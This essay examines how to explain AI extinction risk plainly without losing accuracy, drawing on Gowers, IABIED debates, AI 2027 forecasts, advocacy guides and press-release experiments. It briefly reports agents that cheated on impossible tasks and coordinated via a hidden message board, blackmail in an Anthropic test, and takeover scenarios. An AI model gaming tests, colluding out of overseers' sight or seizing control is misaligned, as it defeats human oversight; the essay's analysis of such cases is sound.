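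### Simple texts can make a subject look easier than it is

A clear, short text may make readers feel ready to judge a question they barely understand. Psychologists have found this effect in experiments with popular science articles. If it also occurs with AI risk, a simple explanation could be accurate about AI and still lead readers to overestimate how much they know.

*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) shows how much even a very able outsider may have to learn to follow the debate. Timothy Gowers is a mathematician with a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the field. In 2026 he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he should be. He describes the debate as a series of layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to people when they first think about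 the subject, the next contains the standard answers, the next the replies to those answers, and so on. He says that until recently his own objections all came from the bottom layer.

His main one was that an AI would have to want to kill us, and he doubted that it could want anything. He raised it in January 2025 in a three-hour recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction. The recording never appeared, and Gowers suspects that this was partly because he offered little beyond first-layer arguments. He now thinks that AI systems do have wants, in the sense of "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, quotes this definition and summarises how Gowers divides the risk into steps:

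P(extinction) = P(AI has wants) × P(it wants to kill us, if it has wants) × P(it is able to, if it wants to)

Gowers puts the first probability at "basically 100%". A reader who takes "wants" to mean conscious desire might put it at 10%, and then can't consistently put the whole risk above 10%, whatever they think about the other two steps. One ordinary word can therefore lower a reader's estimate of the risk tenfold, and a short text may not warn that the word has a special meaning. Other capable readers also question this step. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter on it, but in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, a computer scientist still asks whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. The computer scientist readily accepts that a cunning AI bent on destroying humanity could do it.

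Gowers's experience also provides much of the reply to this argument. He had read very little about the subject when he formed his early confidence, so it didn't come from a simple text. One reason he hadn't read more was fear of what he might have to do about it. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. When he did read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they wrote for the general public, he finished it within 24 hours and found it useful for organising his thoughts. It didn't give him false certainty, as he writes that he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. But he is used to hard arguments, and a less experienced reader might come away much surer.

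A short text can help keep readers from thinking they understand more than they do by including the first objection and its answer. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) applies a finding from persuasion research to teaching people about AI. In studies that began with the psychologist William McGuire in 1961, people who had heard only support for a belief gave it up more easily than people who had also seen weak arguments against it refuted. Komissarov hasn't yet tested the approach properly for AI, and the earlier studies measured how firmly people held a belief, not how well they understood it. Still, an explanation of extinction risk could add, "You may think a computer can't want anything. Here 'want' means only that it keeps acting towards a goal." This would give readers some of the detail that the simple explanation leaves out and show them that it leaves detail out.

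### Precision costs attention

An accurate message does no good if nobody reads it. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this problem in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that he and his colleagues were obliged as scientists to include all their doubts and caveats, but that they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required broad public support and therefore media coverage. To get that coverage, he said, they had to offer frightening scenarios and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

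Critics often quoted Schneider without that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon attributed to him the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which he had never said. Schneider replied that he had been complaining about soundbites, not recommending exaggeration. He explained that nobody gets enough time on the air to cover either all the caveats or all the plausible threats. In *We Shouldn't Have to Choose Between Effectiveness & Honesty*, the physicist Paul Roman wrote that the misquotation was crude but roughly captured Schneider's meaning, and insisted that a scientist has no alternative to honesty. Roman has a point about the interview, since "balance" suggests that a scientist might give up some honesty for some effect. But he doesn't say what a scientist with thirty seconds on television should leave out.

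Schneider offered two ways out of the bind. One was to publish at every length, from newspaper editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. The other was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. His favourite was that greenhouse gases load the dice towards certain outcomes, such as more warming. Only a long series of rolls can prove that dice are loaded. Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change*, welcomes the range of publications but suspects that the metaphors serve to win political support more than to increase understanding. In her view, scientists face the bind only when they try to influence the public and policy, not when they simply report a new finding. The dice metaphor seems to be a counterexample to her complaint about metaphors, because it correctly explains why one hot summer proves very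 little.

Some people in AI safety want public explanations to favour effect over accuracy much more than they do now. In 2026 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them write, counted nine AI safety emails in one week, averaging 2,699 words. The commenter admired them but wanted something else for the 99% of people who might give the subject a few minutes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could have started a public debate, the commenter said, but people in the field killed its momentum by saying that matters weren't so simple and that many scenarios turn out well. "We have to choose," the commenter wrote, arguing that campaigners should first frighten people into paying attention and start hedging once the subject is on the political agenda. The commenter openly defends this approach while admitting that engaging content exaggerates and oversimplifies.

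Such a plan could make the public better informed, as the example of the invented expert shows. Imagine a reader who has never thought about AI and gives a 97% chance to no catastrophe and 1% to each of the other outcomes. He starts about 1.19 bits from the expert. If the two headlines affect him as they did the readers in the table, "AI could kill everyone" reduces the gap to 0.76, a gain of 0.43 bits, and the headline with the 15% reduces it to 0.12, a gain of 1.07. In a population of such readers, the blunt headline therefore produces a larger total gain if it reaches more than about two and a half times as many people, which it may well do. But people who already take the risk seriously can end up further from the expert than they began, as the reader with 25% on each outcome did.

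The commenter gives no evidence about audiences or about whether precision ended the book's momentum. Most books lose the public's attention within months, whatever their supporters say. The two-stage plan also has the weakness Moore finds in well-leading. When the campaigners begin to hedge, the public will learn that they exaggerated and may stop listening just when the details start to matter.

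Qualifiers may not be what loses the audience. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, compares a protest poster that reads "AI WILL KILL US ALL" with a long post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, and complains that the post buries the danger "within paragraphs of dry qualifiers". Yet one sentence Wennerberg quotes from the post is as frightening as the poster, even though it includes a number, a time limit and a "maybe". In it, Shlegeris puts the chance at maybe 20% that, within a year, misaligned AI will stop you from living normally, because you are dead or enslaved or because of the surrounding damage. Shlegeris could have put that sentence first and the caveats below it. Wennerberg also criticises Evan Hubinger's short, plain estimate of more than 10% for sounding like "a fun little factoid". The fault there was the tone, which removing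 qualifiers would not have fixed.

### When a simplification is true enough

Some philosophers of science argue that a departure from the full truth isn't always a loss. Scientists rely on statements they know to be false. Physicists treat the molecules of a gas as points that have no size and don't attract one another, and the resulting law predicts the behaviour of ordinary air very well. Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that a falsehood of this kind can give real understanding if its distance from the truth doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that the right simplification depends on which causal pattern a scientist is trying to understand, so two scientists with different questions may rightly simplify the same thing in incompatible ways.

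The claim that an AI "wanted to pass the test" is a good example to test this on. According to Cheung, who draws on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a collection of cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. The collection's designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Training had made the agents very persistent, and those with impossible tasks kept looking for a way to cheat. One found that it could leave messages for others in a shared store of software, and asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used the resulting message board.

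"It wanted to pass" is accurate enough for a manager deciding whether to leave such an agent unsupervised with a hard task and a network connection. It leads the manager to expect that the agent will look for another way when the honest one fails, which is what happened. But the same words mislead someone asking whether the agents felt frustrated or deserve blame, because the record of their behaviour doesn't settle either question.

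The words can mislead the manager too. Cheung notes that a person wouldn't go to such lengths for a stupid test, so a reader who pictures a human employee will expect the agent to give up sooner than it does. This weakens the comparison with physics. A physicist who treats molecules as points knows that they aren't, and knows roughly at what pressure the law stops working. A newspaper reader told that an AI "wanted" something doesn't know the limits of that description, so the writer has to state them. One sentence is enough: "The agents acted as if they wanted to pass, and kept trying long after a person would have given up, but nobody knows whether they felt anything."

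## Writing a version that is both plain and correct

Researchers sometimes conclude from one bad attempt that a claim can't be both plain and correct. Before accepting this, an editor or official should try to write a better version, or ask the researcher to try. Five changes are worth making, in this order.

### Five changes to try

A writer can start by putting the conclusion and the confidence in separate sentences. In "AI poses a credible threat of extinction", readers can't tell whether "credible" means 1% or 60%. "AI could kill everyone. I think that's unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" separates the claim from the speaker's doubt. Forecasts become unclear when only a verb indicates the probability. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of the company's wording,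 such as "we expect", suggests a probability above 50%, while other statements leave a different impression.

The next step is to replace jargon with ordinary words that mean the same thing. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, advises the public in *How to discuss AI Risks* to say "human extinction" instead of "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment". Both phrases are easy to understand, but both change the meaning. Some existential disasters would leave survivors, so a writer who swaps the terms turns an estimate of existential risk into an estimate of extinction risk. Alignment is about an AI's aims, and a developer might keep a badly misaligned AI under control by cutting it off from the internet. "Making sure an AI pursues the aims its developers intended" is closer to what alignment means, and it also avoids jargon.

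It helps to give chances as "3 in 10" rather than "30%". *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people who struggle with numbers understand the first form better. For AI risk, giving any number at all is often the bigger improvement. In a short review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". A critic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares now leads, thought this might be a polite way to describe a danger of 1 in 10,000. MacAskill's own estimate was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. If a specialist can misread two words by a factor of a hundred or more, so can a newspaper reader. When an event can happen only once, readers may wonder what the ten cases in "3 in 10" are, so it helps to add "in her judgement".

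The condition comes fourth, and it can change the number a great deal. A philosophy blogger called Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity at 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, sets out the judgements behind this figure. The blogger gives a 90% chance that someone builds AI that could try to seize power, a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves it misaligned, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that people don't catch it and stop it, and an 80% chance that it could then defeat humanity:

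0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

Now suppose that someone does build such an AI, and has only ordinary training to rely on. The first and third numbers drop out:

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.096

So the blogger could truthfully say either "about 1 in 40" or "about 1 in 10", depending on the condition. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of disaster, but only if someone builds superintelligence with present methods. The fair comparison is therefore with the blogger's 1 in 10. A journalist who compares their near certainty with the blogger's 2.6% exaggerates a disagreement that is already very large. Harms also distrusts multiplying the probabilities, because he thinks people tend to give every step a middling probability, so adding steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

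The last step is to move the detail into a second layer, such as an appendix or a linked page, and tell readers where to find it. Bogucka and colleagues tested a short layer on 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Each participant received either a one-page card or a full report on the risks and benefits of a proposed AI system, then wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. All three groups finished faster and wrote better emails with the card. But the study measured how well people did a task, and people can write a good email while being wrong about how likely a harm is.

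The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, has a short executive summary, a longer summary for policymakers and a full text with the evidence. This layering works only if someone who reads just the executive summary reaches the same conclusion as someone who reads everything. An official who read only that the systems of early 2026 posed no immediate risk of loss of control would be too relaxed about later systems, however well the full text explained the uncertainty about them.

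### Explaining how it could happen

The best-known short statement of AI risk is a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It calls for making the prevention of human extinction by AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists.

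The signatories agreed that AI carries some risk of extinction and that reducing it deserves a worldwide effort. They didn't have to agree on a probability, a date or a policy, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign alongside someone who puts it at 90%. This suited the organisers. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their preamble, which explained that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The statement is good evidence that prominent experts take extinction seriously, but readers learn very little from it about how worried to be.

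It also lost accuracy within hours. The center titled its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget ran *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. Both headlines imply that the risks are equally large, but two risks can both deserve priority without being the same size. Lack of space can't explain the error, because "alongside" is shorter than "on par with".

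The computer scientist Nello Cristianini objected that the statement doesn't explain how extinction could happen. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, separately emailed a news organisation a list of pathways, including the use of AI to create bioweapons. The omission matters to anyone who has to act on the statement, because a government that mainly fears bioweapons might restrict who can use an AI system, while one that mainly fears misalignment might restrict what companies build. A second plain sentence could have covered both: "People might use AI to design a deadly disease, or an AI with aims of its own might take control." Adding it would have kept the statement accurate but lost signatures, since some of the people who agreed that the risk exists may not have agreed on where it comes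 from.

A detailed example of how AI could cause a catastrophe can mislead readers too. In Scientific American, Vermeer describes an AI that secretly arranges the production of a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, and heats the planet until humans have nowhere to live. The scenario is easy to follow, but Vermeer says it would be immensely difficult to carry out and could not happen by accident. Some readers may find it far-fetched and dismiss the whole danger, while others may find it so vivid that they think it more likely than Vermeer does. A writer who uses the scenario should therefore present it as one example and say how difficult it would be.

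### Choosing how strong a claim to make

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is long enough to explain how extinction could happen, and Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. But most people will read only the title, which includes just half of the book's condition, that someone builds a superintelligence. The full thesis, quoted by Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also requires that it be built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. Kraus also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares aren't worried about any existing system, which readers can't learn from the title either.

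Even the word "it" is less clear than it looks. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms defines it as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Clara Collier, who had criticised the book in *More Was Possible*, replied that this builds the conclusion into the definition. She doubts that every misaligned superintelligence would be capable of taking over, because doing so might require laboratory experiments that no amount of intelligence can speed up.

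The title also expresses complete confidence. Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed against humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superintelligence. Before then, for instance, people may use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones, or alarming accidents may lead governments to act. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the claim extraordinary and objects that the book offers thought experiments instead of evidence. Many of the book's supporters are also less sure than its authors. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz restates the title with "[Probably]" in the middle. Collier says she would have accepted *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*.

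Harms replies that critics confuse a claim with a level of confidence. He says the book argues that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident after reading one book on a controversial topic. This rule is sensible, but readers have to work out for themselves how much less confident to be, and many will simply adopt the writers' confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares could have removed the problem with one sentence: "We are nearly certain, after many years of work on this, but you shouldn't be after one book."

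One of Collier's complaints is that the book says too little about a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden jump from AI that is weaker than people to AI that is far stronger. The book covers the idea in two sentences in the introduction, but she thinks its argument depends on it, because with gradual progress developers could learn from their failures with weaker systems. According to Collier, Yudkowsky answered that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Harms agrees with him, and compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. We might have years of relevant experience with spacecraft and still get only one attempt at deflecting the asteroid, because a failure would kill everyone.

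In a later reply, Collier conceded that some of her wording had been inaccurate, but maintained that the book needs a sudden jump to show that present methods *will* fail, though not to show that they *might*. If she is right, "might" would have been more accurate and also easier to defend in a short text, because a weaker claim needs fewer premises. Writers who can't fit all the support for a claim into the available space should consider claiming less before they conclude that the space is too small.

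The weaker claim might also be enough for the decisions people face. In an exchange with the MIRI critic about MacAskill's review, Shlegeris said that claims much weaker than the book's are the main ones that matter for decisions, and that the authors chose to emphasise a stronger claim they fail to justify. MacAskill worries about how readers respond to the strong version. He once tried to persuade someone who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety, but the person took "AI safety" to mean "stop AI development", thought that would never happen and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guesses that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a big factor. This is only one conversation. Supporters of a halt also answer that the weaker measures MacAskill prefers won't keep anyone alive.

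The book has a large online supplement. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Resources for Introduction* that the book covers the entire core argument and the supplement answers questions chapter by chapter. This works well for the question of whether one AI or many would take over. They say in the supplement that this is hard to predict, and they think the outcome is the same either way. It works less well for the comparisons with nuclear reactors and space probes that they use to show how hard alignment is. Kraus found that they acknowledge in the supplement that some comparisons make alignment look easier, which someone reading only the book would want to know.

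Being blunt didn't make the book easy for everyone to read, either. Transformer's *Book Review* recommends its message but calls it a chore to read. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reader who wanted a clear explanation of the experts' worries finds the argument vague and abstract. The book has at least given critics a definite argument to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument, so they respond to the book's. They have a stake in the matter, since critics of their company, Mechanize, say its work will destroy the world.

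### Putting a year in the title

A date makes a forecast much easier to remember. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how superhuman AI might arrive, with one ending in which companies race ahead and another in which they slow down. Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

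A forecaster's most likely year can differ from her median. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later years and "never". Her most likely year is 2027, though she gives it only a 20% chance. Her median is 2029, the year in which the combined chance reaches 50%.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives median forecasts from two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The group uses the term for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

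| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported the change but overstated it. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared an old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. It also admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. The table shows a real delay of two to four years. A plain subtitle such as "Our most likely year, though it will probably take longer" could have prevented most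 of the confusion.

The forecast also had technical weaknesses. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the computer model behind it. The critic, a computational physicist, had help from Lifland in checking the article for errors. As *The practical value of flawed models* explains, much of the criticism concerns the model's assumption that the length of task an AI can do may grow "superexponentially", so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. A simple example shows how much this matters. If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for any number of doublings, even infinitely many, is never more than:

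6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

An AI on this curve would therefore pass every possible level within five years. If every doubling took six months, it would complete only ten doublings in that time. Lifland released an updated model and moved his median for AGI to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. titotal said the update met some of the objections but not most. The sentence "Our date depends heavily on the assumption that progress will keep speeding up" would explain the weakness to readers without the equation.

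Even with a better date, the story's details would be a problem. They help readers picture what might happen, but each one makes the story as a whole less probable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the authors tried to choose the most likely course for the main events, then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they gave the AIs' aims in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

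In 2026 the forecasts moved back towards 2027, the year in the story's title. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the story. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated 70% to 90%. The forecasters also admitted that they had not been clear about whether their dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown, for example by governments. From then on, the dates assumed that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed.

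In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone who had read in January that they had given up on 2027 was now badly out of date. A forecast like this needs its date and its condition, which together take about ten words.

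### What the campaigners' guides advise

Most people who explain AI risk aren't forecasters, and some learn what to say from guides. The Center for AI Safety's guide and *Talking to friends and the public*, by the campaign group ControlAI, both recommend starting from concerns the listener already has, avoiding jargon and admitting uncertainty. The center warns against scripts, while ControlAI supplies sample speeches.

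The center sums up the case in two sentences: many experts believe we will soon create AI far more intelligent and powerful than humans, and there is "a good chance" that we won't be able to control it. The sentences are clear, but "a good chance" could mean anything from 5% to 80%, and "many experts" could be most of the field or a small part of it. The guide also lists AIs blackmailing humans among "real incidents". The well-known example comes from an Anthropic experiment set in a fictional office, so the guide should add "in a test".

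ControlAI's guide is more likely to mislead people, although each piece of advice sounds reasonable. It tells people to quote industry leaders and prominent scientists, including Dario Amodei, who gives a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilisation". In a conversation about extinction, a listener will probably hear that as a 10% to 25% chance that everyone dies. None of the quoted experts doubts the danger, so somebody who hears only these quotations will also think that experts agree more than they do.

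The guide also recommends "bridging", in which the speaker acknowledges an objection and then returns to a core message. In its example, a sceptic asks whether the risk is real, and the speaker answers that the heads of AI companies are worried. That is relevant evidence, but the sceptic still doesn't know why they are worried or whether they are right. A better answer would address the objection, even if only by saying "I don't know".

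Comparisons with familiar technologies need similar care. ControlAI compares AI to nuclear power and says it is too late to add fundamental safety features once a reactor is running. But operators added emergency power and cooling equipment to many existing reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The comparison also assumes that developers could not learn from failures and correct them, which Collier and Harms disagree about. It would be accurate to say, "Some researchers fear that the first serious AI failure, like a reactor meltdown, could happen too quickly to stop."

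### One claim at three lengths

A specialist might state the central claim about AI risk like this:

> If people build AI far smarter than humans using methods like today's, there is a chance too large to ignore that its goals will differ from what we intended and that it will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future as a result. Informed estimates of that chance range from 10% or less to more than 90%, and there is no established way to decide between them.

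In 20 words, it could be:

> An AI far smarter than people, built with today's methods, could kill everyone. Experts disagree about how likely that is.

In 80 words:

> Companies are trying to build AI far smarter than people. No one yet knows how to make sure such an AI would pursue the aims its makers intended. If they built one with today's methods, it could take control from humans permanently, and perhaps kill everyone. Some people who study the danger think this is almost certain. Others say the chance is 1 in 10 or less. These are personal judgements, because nothing quite like this has happened before.

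In 250 words:

> Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well on the tasks they set. Nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to be sure what aims the AI will pursue, where "aims" means only that it keeps working towards something, as a chess program works towards winning. Several companies are trying to build AI far smarter than people. If they do so with today's methods, its aims may differ from ours, and it may resist being switched off, since it could not reach its aims if it were off. It could then take control permanently, and perhaps kill everyone. Some people who study the danger think this is almost certain, while others put the chance at 1 in 10 or less. They disagree about how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong ones could defeat humanity, and whether people would notice earlier failures and stop in time. No experiment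 has settled these questions, so these estimates are personal judgements rather than measurements. Safer methods would lower the chance, so some people want governments to stop companies from building such an AI until those methods exist. In early 2026 an international group of experts judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, but could not say how likely it was in the future. Their report, the International AI Safety Report, is a starting point for anyone who wants the evidence on both sides.

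| What the technical claim contains or depends on | 20 words | 80 words | 250 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition: built with today's methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experts disagree about the chance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How far apart their estimates are | No | Yes | Yes |
| The estimates are judgements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humans might survive but lose control | No | Yes | Yes |
| Why the AI might resist people | No | No | Yes |
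| Why experts disagree | No | No | Yes |
| Where to find the evidence | No | No | Yes |

None of the three can show how one answer affects another. For example, a person who expects AI progress to be gradual will probably also expect more warnings and more time to develop better methods, so changing one answer can change the whole estimate. Readers would need to follow those connections to judge whose estimate to trust, and explaining them takes at least a long article. The 250-word version can only list the questions and where to read more.

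The shortest version may also mislead people who use AI every day, who might take "an AI far smarter than people" to mean a product they already have. The author may not notice this problem, so an editor could check by asking a few readers whether such an AI exists today. If several say yes, the version needs to add "No such AI exists yet."

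## What experiments on simplifying science have found

Experiments in health, climate and political communication offer a check on the claim that accuracy and plainness conflict. If they do, careful wording should reduce readers' attention or trust, and plain wording should reduce their understanding or respect. Researchers found little sign that caution reduces attention. Admitting doubt in vague words reduced trust somewhat, but giving a numerical range reduced it very little. Plain language improved understanding, though it made scientists seem slightly less intelligent and made readers too sure of their own judgement.

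### Caution and news coverage

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerating research. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, looked for where the exaggeration began. They compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles they described and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted three kinds of exaggeration: advice that went further than the article's, causal claims that were stronger than the article's when the study had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people that the article had not drawn from its work on animals or cells.

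| | Advice | Cause and effect | Conclusions about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases that exaggerated | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| News stories that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| News stories that exaggerated, after a release that did not | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Exaggerated releases that got any coverage | 59% | 57% | 50% |
| Other releases that got any coverage | 52% | 50% | 43% |

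*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) points out that most of the exaggeration was already in the press releases, which scientists approve. In each of the last two rows, exaggerated releases did better by about seven points. That difference could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real advantage. For advice, the plausible range ran from 6 points worse to 21 points better. Press officers may also exaggerate findings to make up for their dullness, which would hide a benefit of exaggeration.

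Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, re-examined the question using British press releases from 2014 and 2015. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, which covered the same two years, found that overstated releases were still strongly linked to overstated news, but that the share of releases overstating a correlation fell from 28% to 13% after the original study was widely publicised. The samples were small and the fall may have had other causes. But if the fall was real, the difficulty of the science had not forced anyone to overstate it.

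Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the story (*Claims of causality in health news*). Nine British press offices sent them releases on health research just before publication, and the analysis covered 312. The researchers chose at random which changes to suggest for each release. For some, they suggested a headline and main claim that matched the evidence. If a study had found only a correlation between wine and cancer, for example, they suggested "may increase" instead of "increases". For others, they suggested an extra sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases got both suggestions, and the rest got only a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

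Releases got coverage 55% of the time, with or without the suggested claims. This is limited evidence that accurate claims don't reduce coverage, because the two sets of releases were very similar. The main claim matched the evidence in 91% of releases in the groups with suggested claims and in 82% of the others. Many press offices had already begun to write cautiously on their own, and some turned the suggestions down.

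The explicit caveats made for a sharper comparison, since about 40% of the releases in those groups ended up with such a sentence, against 17% of the rest. Coverage was 53% with the suggestion and 56% without it. If the caveats caused that whole gap, each one lowered a release's chance of coverage by about 13 percentage points:

(0.56 − 0.53) / (0.40 − 0.17) ≈ 0.13

The gap may well be chance. When Adams and colleagues compared releases by their final wording instead of their random groups, 66% of those with the sentence got coverage, against 52% of those without it. But press officers may take more care over important studies, which would attract coverage anyway. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) mentions a study by Schat and colleagues that found slightly less coverage for releases with caveats. The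 evidence is against a large loss of coverage, but a modest one remains possible.

The trial provides better evidence on whether journalists keep caveats. When a press release explained whether the study could show cause and effect, only 20% of the resulting stories did so too. Journalists were much more likely to keep caution that was part of the main claim. For studies that had found only a correlation, 64% of stories made a cautious main claim if the release did, and 34% if it did not. Researchers who want a doubt to reach the public should therefore put it in the main claim. There is a fair chance that journalists will keep the "could" in "AI could kill everyone", but they will probably drop a later sentence about personal judgement.

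Bott and colleagues tested how caveats affect readers by giving 164 people nine shortened press releases. Some had no caveat, some ended with a general one that called for more research, and some ended with a specific one that also gave a reason for caution. One group of readers rated how confident the researchers were, on a scale from 0 to 100, and another rated how interesting the story was. The general caveat lowered confidence ratings by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19, while interest ratings changed by less than half a point. In a later experiment, readers rated appealing topics 10 points more interesting than dull ones, and a caveat changed interest by about 0.2 points.

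They also put 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom and asked which press releases deserved a story. Caveats made no detectable difference to the students' choices, and the reasons the students most often cited were appeal, audience size and novelty. Working editors may choose differently. In the online experiments, Bott and colleagues paid people to read each story to the end, so they could not detect whether readers would otherwise have given up early, which matters to campaigners.

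Another of their experiments used caveats that made no sense. For example, a story about testosterone reducing empathy added "one caveat", which was that testosterone had also increased activity in a certain part of the brain. This is no reason to doubt the finding, yet such caveats led readers to rate the researchers as about 6 points less confident. The experiment shows that people can respond to a caveat without taking in what it says. Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if many readers won't understand it. That advice is questionable if the aim is accuracy, because readers who become more doubtful for no good reason are not better informed.

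### Uncertainty and trust

Even if caveats don't bore people, researchers may fear that they make experts look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with four online experiments on 4,249 people and then a test on a live news site. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for unemployment) or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

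| Average rating | Estimate only | With a range | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

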